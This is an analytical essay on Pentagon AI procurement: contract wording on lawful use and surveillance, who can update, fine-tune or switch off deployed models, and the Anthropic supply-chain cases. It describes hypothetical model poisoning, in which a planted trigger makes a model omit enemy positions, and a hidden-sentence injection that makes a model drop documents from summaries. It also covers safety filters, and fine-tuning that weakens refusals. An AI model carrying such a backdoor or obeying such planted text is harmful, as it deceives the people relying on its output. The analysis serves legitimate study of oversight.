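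The main objection to the clause is that it makes every hard question depend on what counts as "lawful", which the government usually decides first. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology gave an example in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026). American authorities may legally buy commercial data about people's lives, and an AI model could combine location records, search histories and purchases into detailed profiles of millions of people. Jain says current law does not prohibit this, so a lab that accepts "all lawful uses" without further restrictions has accepted this use too.

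OpenAI accepted the phrase "any lawful use", with additions. Press coverage of the May announcement of eight suppliers reported that Google, NVIDIA and others had also agreed to it, but their exact terms for classified networks are not public. Tillipman reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff he assumed xAI would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". This was a competitor's guess and is poor evidence of what xAI signed.

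The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, proposed something similar and then softened it. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause from March, defined the "Contractor" as the company with the direct GSA contract. It would have barred AI systems from refusing work because of the discretionary policies of that contractor or its service provider. A reseller could therefore have been in breach if the model refused work because a lab had trained it to.

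GSA's June redraft of its AI contract clause pulled back from a licence covering "any lawful Government purpose" (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). It also gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix problems before GSA could end a contract for cause. GSA issued the clause around 1 October, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The clause applies to GSA's own contracts and would not change an OTA between a lab and the Pentagon.

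### OpenAI's published wording

Among the companies supplying AI models for the Pentagon's classified networks, only OpenAI has contract wording that the public can read at any length. It published two paragraphs of the contract on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added two sentences on 2 March.

| Use | What the published wording provides | What sets the limit |
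|---|---|---|
| Any use | The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes" | Applicable law, operational requirements, and "well-established safety and oversight protocols" |
| Autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct" them where a human must have control | Law, regulation or Pentagon policy |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The system will not take over decisions that need a human's approval | The same authorities |
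| Americans' private information | No "unconstrained monitoring" | The Constitution, surveillance laws, an executive order and Pentagon directives |
| Domestic law enforcement | None, with exceptions | The Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other law |
| Domestic surveillance (added 2 March) | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | "Applicable laws" and a stated understanding between the parties |

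The three red lines announced in OpenAI's blog post are stricter than this wording. One of them forbids any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids this only where some rule already requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy and no law required human control, directing autonomous weapons could cross OpenAI's red line without violating the published prohibition.

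The March addition closed a gap. The earlier text covered only "private information", which did not stop the Pentagon from using personal data bought from brokers, according to Axios reporting cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). As of 3 March, the parties had reportedly not yet signed the new language.

OpenAI's announcement also said that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services without a new agreement, but the contract sentences it quoted do not include that assurance. The assurance also does not cover some related work. Nolan explains that the Defense Intelligence Agency does part of its work under the laws for military operations and part under those for intelligence, and that the two kinds of work can look much alike. Poulson found that OpenAI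 also had a separate $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, whose commander has also served as director of the NSA.

The excerpts do not define "domestic surveillance" or describe how the parties resolve disputes. They also include no indemnity clause, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses.

### Does "consistent with applicable law" add any limit?

*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that most of OpenAI's February language merely repeats the permission for all lawful purposes, because the government has to obey the law whether or not a contract requires it. Each apparent ban has an exception for lawful uses. The paper quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who found only one real restriction beyond the law, that the Pentagon must follow its own policies. The Pentagon can change those policies whenever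 it likes.

Repeating the law in a contract can still give a company a new remedy. OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of somebody else's Fourth Amendment rights (the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches). But if the Pentagon has promised OpenAI that it will respect the Fourth Amendment, OpenAI could sue for breach of contract, according to Washington Technology. Such a promise gives the company some standing to argue about what the law means, but it does not prohibit any lawful use.

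The March addition probably does prohibit one lawful use. If Jain is right that the government may legally analyse data it has bought, a promise not to monitor Americans with such data goes beyond existing law. A government lawyer could reply that the addition bans only illegal surveillance, because its first sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". But that would make the second sentence, which mentions purchased data "for the avoidance of doubt", almost redundant, so the better reading is that the parties meant to prohibit this use.

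How much the published sentences rule out depends on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Tillipman raises the problem of incidental results. An analyst might ask ChatGPT to map a foreign smuggling network using purchased phone records, and the model might produce profiles of 3,000 Americans who had contact with the network. The Pentagon could say that it was tracking smugglers and did not intend to monitor Americans. The published sentences do not specify what the analyst must then do with the profiles.

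### Does citing today's law freeze it?

OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so its models must stay within the current rules even if those rules change. When a critic asked where the contract said so, Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that the company had intended "applicable law" to mean "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

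Howard and Versweyveld think this is wrong, and Supreme Court cases support them. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railway had given a couple free travel for life to settle an injury claim. Congress later banned free passes, and the Court held that the couple could no longer enforce the deal. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had contracts that required them to follow "all applicable" laws, but that phrase did not protect them from a later law that removed favourable accounting rules the government had promised them. Parties who want their contract governed by the law as it stood at signing can include an explicit "freezing clause". These clauses appear mainly in international investment agreements, and OpenAI has not published one.

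The precedents show that a contract cannot stop Congress from changing the law, but they do not rule out a promise by the Pentagon to do less than the law allows. The railway broke its promise because keeping it had become illegal. If a future rule allows the military to use AI weapons with less human control, the Pentagon could obey that rule and still keep a promise to be more careful. The banks in *Winstar* won because the Court held that the government could be liable for breaking its promise even though the new law was valid.

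OpenAI's problem is therefore mainly the contract's wording. Its best evidence is that the contract cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, "25 January 2023". Washington Technology treats the date as a sign, but not proof, that the parties had a particular version in mind. The sentence containing the date describes the testing that the directive requires, but does not plainly say that the 2023 version will always apply. The separate sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Mulligan's reading is hard to defend from the published text, although an unpublished definition could support it.

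This question now has practical consequences because Trump's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days and review it every year. Under OpenAI's reading, its models must still meet the old standards after any update, while under its critics' reading, the contract will follow each revision.

### What is termination worth?

OpenAI says it could respond to a breach by ending the contract. It would first have to discover the breach, and ending the contract would not undo a surveillance programme that had already run.

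Under ordinary defence contracts, a company often cannot stop work during a dispute. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the standard disputes clause requires the company to "proceed diligently" until the dispute is over. If it stops early, it may itself be in breach, and a poor performance record can hurt its later bids. The remedy it eventually gets is usually money. An OTA falls outside the Contract Disputes Act, so OpenAI may have negotiated something better, such as a right to suspend the service at once. The published excerpts don't show whether it did, or whether it accepted the standard clause or something worse.

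It may be more practical for a lab to finish the work and not seek a follow-on contract when its OTA expires. Google did this with the original Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees had asked Google to cancel the contract, but management refused, and Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel anyway. Waiting for the OTA to expire does little to help a lab with a misuse in the first month.

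A lab's threat to leave can still give it some leverage before anyone breaks a promise. Replacing a model takes the Pentagon time and effort, so officials have a reason to keep the supplier satisfied. This leverage has weakened since the Pentagon began buying from several labs, because a commander who loses ChatGPT may be able to switch to Grok or Gemini. Where the military has no good substitute, the government may not let the lab go. Commanders once depended heavily on Claude. According to a *Washington Post* report from that time, cited by Tillipman, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

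Any lab's lawyers would also mention Anthropic's supply-chain designation before advising their client to walk out.

### OpenAI's answer to its critics

OpenAI defends its agreement by citing technical and staffing controls as well as the contract's wording. It says it will run its models only in the cloud, keep "full discretion" over the safety stack and involve security-cleared staff, including safety researchers. Its software could then block a forbidden request before the model answered it. The company argues that this protects its red lines better than Anthropic's earlier deal did, because other labs had relied mainly on usage policies. It adds that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on or near the weapon, which its agreement does not allow. OpenAI also says the Pentagon told it that mass domestic surveillance was illegal and that the Pentagon did not plan to conduct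 it.

The safety stack is the strongest part of OpenAI's case. Tillipman, who is sceptical of the contract language, agrees that a technical block might prevent misuse when it matters, which a lawsuit cannot do. She also asks which term takes precedence if the safety stack blocks something lawful. The Pentagon could cite its right to use the system for "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI its discretion over the safety stack.

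Hegseth's January memo suggests that the Pentagon would expect its own right to prevail. The June memorandum adds to the pressure on OpenAI, because tightening a filter without approval might count as altering or degrading a system the military depends on. Altman has told staff he hopes the quality of OpenAI's models will make the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That commercial hope depends on OpenAI keeping its lead. If the agreement contains a firmer rule for such a conflict, it may be in the "System Oversight" section, which the government redacted.

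## Who can change, replace or switch off the model?

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot reach a copy of Claude once it is running on a Pentagon network, and that the copy doesn't change by itself. Whoever can install a new copy or turn off the servers therefore has practical control over the model.

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together, so its maker cannot repair it by changing a few lines of code, as an app developer can. Anthropic can therefore repair Claude only by training a whole new model, and analysts keep using the old one until the Pentagon approves its replacement.

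In his memo justifying Anthropic's designation, Emil Michael also warned that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. That cannot happen to a copy already in place, but the copy's answers can become less useful as the world changes. A model that finished training in 2025 has no information about a militia formed in 2026 unless somebody supplies it. The model may also answer the same question differently on different days, even when its weights stay the same. Trope gives this variation as one reason why AI systems are less stable than a word processor.

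An integrator can also change how a static model behaves. Palantir, for example, could rewrite the standing instructions that Maven sends to the model with each question, or connect the model to another database.

OpenAI, by contrast, says it will keep "running and updating classifiers" in its classified cloud deployment. Classifiers are smaller models that sort requests or answers into permitted and forbidden. A new one can block a dangerous category of request without retraining the main model, so OpenAI may have a quick remedy that Anthropic lacked. This claim is based on OpenAI's own description, and the contract sentences it published do not mention classifiers. Someone must also carry each new classifier into a network with no internet connection, and OpenAI has not explained how that works or whether an official must approve the change first.

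### Demanding a new version, or refusing one

In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with the labs for the latest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. The memo makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases.

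The memo gives orders to Pentagon staff and does not oblige a lab to deliver anything. A contract could impose that duty, but the contract language OpenAI has published contains no delivery deadline. The 30 days also start only when a lab releases a model to the public. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 as part of a programme for defensive cybersecurity, briefed officials before letting anyone outside the company use it, and gave government partners access later. If a lab holds back its strongest model in this way, the deadline does not apply and the Pentagon has to negotiate for access.

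The White House memorandum of June 2026 tried to narrow the same gap by giving the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Newer models would solve only part of the problem. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, and blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents on GenAI.mil.

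Thirty days leaves little time for testing. ChatGPT took about six months to reach GenAI.mil, but that was a first installation, and replacing one version with the next should be quicker. Hegseth's memo requires staff to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including testing and authorizations to operate. It also sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not imposed by statute. If the board waives a test and the model then fails in a way the test would have caught, the board should answer for the failure.

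The Pentagon can refuse or delay a new version of Claude by withholding its approval. This right became more important when the government's case against Anthropic shifted to the fear that the company might "poison" a future version. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, had asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, or through updates. When the lab runs the service, it is less clear who decides whether to change versions. Labs regularly retire models on their public services and move customers to newer ones, and OpenAI's published terms do not settle whether the Pentagon could stay on an older version when that happens.

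### Keeping a version the lab has retired

A copy in an enclave keeps working after the lab withdraws the model from public use. A military command may have good reasons to keep it, because the command has tested that version on its own tasks and its analysts know where it tends to go wrong. But the lab may have stopped working on the old model, and OpenAI's published terms do not require the company to support a retired version for any length of time.

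Investigators have a separate reason to want old versions kept. Suppose a model misidentified a building in April and the Pentagon replaced the model in May. To find out whether the model or the data was at fault, an investigator would want to ask the April version the same question, but couldn't if the host had deleted its weights. Neither Hegseth's memo nor the June memorandum requires agencies to archive the versions they replace.

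### Fine-tuning

Anthropic developed Claude Gov itself. Government agencies could ask for changes, but Anthropic decided how to make them. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says that the models were built on direct feedback from government customers and went through the same safety testing as Anthropic's other models. TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security* reports that they were also modified to "refuse less" when handling classified material.

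The Pentagon would like more control than that. In August 2025 it published a guide for its contracting officers on acquiring intellectual-property rights in AI systems. Trope, a lawyer who has analysed the guide, counts nine references to retraining in 15 pages. The guide lists possible objectives, including keeping a system going "without contractor dependence or vendor lock", retraining models on new data, and letting the government or outside partners modify the system.

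These aims come from bad experiences with aircraft. Trope cites a 2006 GAO report about weapons the armed services could not maintain as they wished because they had not acquired the rights to the technical data. The Air Force wanted its own depots to maintain the C-17 transport plane, for example, but some suppliers declined to hand over the necessary data. The GAO concluded that the Pentagon should secure such rights early, while it has the most bargaining power. For a language model, the equivalent data includes the weights, which the 2025 guide lists among the things that determine whether anyone can retrain a model or modify its behaviour.

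Trope's main criticism is that the guide leaves open whether the lab, the Pentagon or a contractor that competes with the lab will do the retraining. If the contract leaves this open too, the two sides may not discover their disagreement until the system is in use. In Trope's hypothetical example, a company supplies a model for aerial reconnaissance, and the Pentagon retrains it to choose targets for a drone's missiles, a use the company thought its licence had ruled out.

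The Pentagon could reply that its missions change and that it cannot reveal secret plans to a company without security clearance. Trope accepts that this is a real difficulty, but expects some companies not to bid if a contract requires them to let the Pentagon do as it likes.

When the Pentagon buys a model as a service, it may be unable to alter the model unless the contract gives it access. OpenAI's cloud arrangement appears to work this way. OpenAI also says it will not provide models without safety training, a promise that would be hard to keep if the Pentagon could fine-tune them freely, because further training can weaken a model's refusals. The June memorandum allows agencies to use "internally customized" AI where a commercial product is unsuitable, but it doesn't override a lab's licence, so an agency would still need the lab's permission or an open model.

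Whoever fine-tunes a model should answer for what the fine-tuning changed. Tests of the original model are weak evidence about the tuned version. If the tuned version makes a serious mistake, an investigator could give both versions the same prompts. A fault that appears in both probably came from the lab, while one that appears only in the tuned version probably came from whoever tuned it.

### Changing the safety filters

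Claude Gov's monitoring tool could not block anything, so there was little for anyone to adjust. The court's order does not explain who in the government or at the cloud host could change the tool's settings.

OpenAI claims "full control" over its filters and says it was unwilling to remove important safeguards to improve performance on national security work. If that is accurate, OpenAI is accountable in a way Anthropic was not. Because it chose the filter settings, it would be responsible if a filter blocked a legitimate request for a bomb's blast radius during an operation, or let through a request that crossed one of OpenAI's red lines. It would be less responsible if it had proposed a change and a Pentagon official had rejected it, so both sides have good reason to record such decisions.

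### Withdrawing the model, and keeping the weights

A lab that hands over its model can stop supplying new versions and answering questions, but the copies already delivered will keep running. The government did not want Anthropic to stop doing either. When Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude, he warned the company to be helpful during the phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences". Hegseth declared that Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months. A few days earlier, he had raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without its restrictions. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told the appeals court that requiring it to keep providing Claude contradicted banning other contractors from using it.

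Anthropic never tested whether it had a right to withdraw. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and after the break Anthropic promised to work towards "a smooth transition".

If OpenAI ended its contract over a breach, the service might stop immediately, because the company runs the safety software in the cloud. But that depends on who holds the weights and who administers the servers, which OpenAI has not disclosed. A contract that follows the June memorandum might let a lab leave but require the model to keep running.

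It is also unclear what happens to the weights after a model is removed. The court's account of the Pentagon's order to remove Anthropic's products does not mention whether staff had to destroy the weights, return them or give Anthropic any confirmation. Anthropic could not have checked, because it had no access to the systems.

An open model avoids most of these arguments. The government can download the weights, fine-tune them and keep them for as long as the licence allows, and no lab can switch them off. This arrangement fits the June memorandum's policy better than any service run by a lab. But without a separate support contract, there may be nobody obliged to fix the model when it goes wrong.

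### What happens when somebody finds a dangerous flaw?

Suppose a researcher using a model through its public service finds that hiding a certain sentence in a document makes the model leave that document out of its summaries. An enemy could plant the sentence in its own files and hope that American forces capture them.

On the public service, the lab can respond within hours by confirming the flaw, adding a filter that looks for the sentence, and switching customers to an older model if the filter doesn't work. Later it can train a version without the flaw and move everyone to it. Customers don't have to install anything, and the lab is clearly answerable from the moment it learns of the problem.

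If the lab has handed over a similar model for use in an enclave, the fix takes a longer route.

1. The lab tests its own copy of the government version to see whether it has the same flaw. It cannot find out whether anyone has exploited the flaw on the secret network, because it cannot read the prompts.
2. The lab warns the Pentagon or the integrator. An integrator that receives the warning has to pass it on.
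3. The organisation using the model decides what to do in the meantime. It could search incoming documents for the sentence, have analysts read the originals, or turn the model off.
4. The lab trains a replacement and delivers it.
5. The cloud hosts and the Pentagon test the replacement, and the authorising official may review the risk again.
6. The host or integrator installs the new model wherever the old one was running.

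Under OpenAI's arrangement, a new classifier might close most of the gap at step 3 if staff could get it onto the network quickly.

The lab is answerable for any delay in giving the warning, since nobody in the enclave can respond to a flaw they don't know about. After a clear warning, the organisation using the model is mainly answerable, because it alone can decide to stop relying on the model, and it knows whether a missing document would spoil a monthly report or lead to someone's death. The June memorandum supports this view by requiring agencies to adopt systems that are controllable, meaning that somebody can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed".

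That doesn't excuse the lab from producing a replacement promptly, or the host from installing it. But neither the memorandum nor OpenAI's published terms set a deadline for a fix, so it would be hard to show that either was late. The organisation might also object that it cannot do without the model during a war. That excuse was stronger when the military depended on Claude alone. Now that the Pentagon has several suppliers, a commander can more easily turn off a faulty model and use another.

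### Removing Claude

Three civilian agencies dropped Claude within about a week of Trump's order of 27 February. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the Treasury removed the models from its systems.

The Pentagon took about seven months to move off Anthropic's products. On 5 March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove them from "all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days, by 1 September. The order also covered contractors' work for the Pentagon. Later that month the California court suspended the supply-chain designation under one of the two laws, but it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and the migration continued.

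Scientific American reported that replacing Claude was slow because engineers had to remove it from each system separately, and every replacement had to pass security reviews before it could handle classified data. One person the magazine interviewed called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating". Models also respond differently to the same instructions, so a prompt refined for Claude might need rewriting for ChatGPT.

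In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By 10 September most of the classified work had switched, and Michael told reporters that day that Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. 정 (2026) reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the Pentagon had missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems. On 5 October, 214 days after the removal order, BBC News Mundo reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

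Seven months is a long time for a change that the president had ordered and rival labs were eager to help with. The 30-day target for new models therefore looks ambitious, although changing suppliers is harder than installing the same lab's next model. Hegseth's January memo offers a sensible remedy by requiring programme managers to insist on modular designs, with enough documentation for another company to connect its software without the main contractor's help. If that works, the Pentagon will depend less on integrators such as Palantir when it replaces a model.

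Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He gave reporters no test results, and a fast or popular model can still be less accurate, so his remarks don't show whether analysts now get better answers.

During the migration, some analysts were still using a model from a company that their department had called a security threat. By Michael's reasoning, any new version from Anthropic might have contained sabotage. If somebody had found a serious flaw in Claude in May, only the Pentagon could have decided whether to install an update from Anthropic that it said it couldn't trust, keep using a model it knew to be faulty, or turn Claude off before a replacement was ready.

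## Is a lab's power over its model a security risk? The Anthropic cases

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, saying the company might use its power over Claude against the military. Anthropic replied that it had no such power once it had delivered the model. Two federal courts weighed these claims under different laws and reached opposite results.

### The negotiation and the ultimatum

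Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its ordinary terms, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and fires without a person's decision. These were the two limits Anthropic kept when the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025. Amodei and Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged emails and draft wording from 4 December to 4 March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Amodei wrote in January that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail. One worry was that Claude, given a surveillance task, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

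The emails stayed polite while the public argument grew sharper. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

At their meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th to accept the Pentagon's term. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as too dangerous for the military to use or as too valuable for it to lose. Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, recalled that Hegseth said nothing about Claude being unsafe or insecure.

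Amodei announced on the 26th that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. President Trump posted his order to all federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

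The government later conceded that no statute authorised so broad a ban, and its lawyers described a much narrower one in court. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, a defence contractor could still use Claude in work for its other customers, and could use it under a general licence to write software for a military system. The designation would apply where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project.

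### Two laws, two definitions

Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that they covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services and relied on two statutes. According to Lawfare, Congress enacted the older one, section 3252 of title 10, after a foreign intelligence service got into the Pentagon's classified networks through malware on a USB drive. The newer one, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

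| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| The effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" the system's operation | To surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" the product's operation |
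| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology and the data on it |
| Warning to the company | None in the statute | Notice and a chance to reply before the decision, unless national security is urgent |
| Where the company can sue | A district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Under both laws, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". But the 2018 definition is easier for the government to meet because it covers "any person", which includes a domestic company that has fallen out with the Pentagon. Under the other law, the government would have to argue that such a company is "an adversary".

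Because section 4713 cases can go only to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one there and one in California.

### The Michael memorandum

Michael's four-page memo, dated Monday 2 March, contains the government's entire rationale for the section 3252 designation. His main claim was that Anthropic's terms restricted the military more than the law did, and so gave the company "an operational veto". He wrote that this met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. He also described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model if a red line were crossed.

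Michael then explained how a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become a threat. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". By his account, Anthropic then became hostile in the press, and finally its leaders questioned a use of Claude during active military operations, though their existing contract clearly allowed it.

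The evidence for two of these complaints turned out to be weak. Michael later said that "approval role" referred to a 4 December meeting, where Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Michael had reason to dislike the idea, since a commander planning a strike would not want to depend on a company executive answering the phone. But the call would have been a way to relax a contractual limit, and Anthropic could not have stopped Claude if nobody had called.

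The complaint about a military operation was based on a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability or objected to the mission. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A negotiator can reasonably keep talking while preparing for failure, but it is harder to see why Michael would want a new contract with a company he had described two days earlier as hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security.

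### From switching Claude off to poisoning it

In a declaration of 17 March, Michael told the California court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that live access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". Their stated concern was now "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly train a harmful behaviour into a replacement model. A poisoned model might, for example, summarise intelligence correctly for months and then leave out enemy positions whenever a certain place name appeared.

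The original charge failed because Anthropic had no access to deployed copies. The company answered the concern about poisoning by pointing to the tests that each new model must pass before the Pentagon installs it. The government did not show that these tests would miss a planted fault. It had also audited the copies of Claude already on its systems but never told the court that it had found anything malicious.

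The poisoning argument is better than the one it replaced, because poisoning requires no connection to the classified network, and testers could easily miss a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. But OpenAI, Google or xAI could do the same, so the case against Anthropic rested on the claim that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, unlike its rivals.

The government's lawyers wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, Anthropic could not have removed the risk by accepting the Pentagon's term on 27 February, even though Hegseth had told it to accept.

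### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that section 3252 concerns covert acts and hacks, "not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The government had given no concrete reason to suspect that Anthropic would commit sabotage. If distrust alone were enough, she reasoned, the Secretary could exclude any supplier he found arrogant or difficult, and the law would hardly limit him.

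The Pentagon also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth stated that no milder measure would do, but nothing in the record shows that anyone considered one, and he left the required discussion of alternatives out of his letters to Congress. The Pentagon's own regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote the assessment one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. That timing is a strong sign that the conclusion was reached before the risk was assessed.

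On free speech, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She pointed to Hegseth's post, in which he accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and to the memo's complaints about the press. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years without calling them a security risk. The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had kept quiet, but Lin did not think it had proved this.

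She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to answer before the designation. A short reply from the company could have corrected Michael's mistake about live access. In ruling on notice, Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the government had labelled a "Chinese military company" without proper notice.

Anthropic had estimated that the government's measures, if they stood, would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's ruling still let the Pentagon end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier. She rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump's order exceeded the president's powers, because the company had not made a sufficient case for it.

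### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The second case went worse for Anthropic from the start. In April the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of a court managing military AI purchases during a war.

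At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges seemed to think the nature of the technology was reason enough for concern. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*.

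The D.C. Circuit judges divided the same way on 25 September in No. 26-1049. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under section 4713. The majority gave three reasons. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. And a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

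The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair chance to respond. On free speech, it held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI.

Henderson dissented, voting for Anthropic. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The summary is probably missing the word "not", because the argument as reported doesn't support her vote and conflicts with what she said at the hearing.

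Both rulings can stand because they concern different legal acts. Lin's ruling set aside the section 3252 designation and blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's order. The D.C. Circuit's ruling left the section 4713 exclusion in place, so Anthropic remained shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain, including as a subcontractor.

### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic might act as "an adversary" that would "subvert" military systems. The D.C. Circuit only had to find support for the view that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. The 2018 law also allows an agency to delay notice in an emergency, which made it easier to excuse the Pentagon for acting before it heard from Anthropic.

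The judges also disagreed about where a lab's power lies. Lin focused on the period after delivery, when Anthropic could do nothing to the model, and on whether the company might secretly corrupt a later version. The D.C. Circuit focused on training. In the court's view, Anthropic's inability to reach the deployed copy hardly matters, because the company has already built its preferences into that copy.

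The majority and Lin also read the same events differently. The refusals that the majority counted against Anthropic presumably include those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Lin treated as an ordinary customer problem. Her reading is better, because refusals by a commercial model are weak evidence about a version that Anthropic adapted for classified work. The majority thought the question about an overseas operation created uncertainty for the Pentagon, whereas Lin saw it as a single remark that led to nothing.

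On free speech, each court could find support in the documents. Anthropic refused the contract term and criticised the government at the same time, and Michael complains about both in his memo. The majority can point out that Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused. Lin can reply that newspapers had already reported the dispute by then, and that nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk before they did. The language of the posts favours Lin. If the Pentagon had only wanted a different contract, it would have had little reason to announce that Anthropic's stance was "fundamentally incompatible with American principles".

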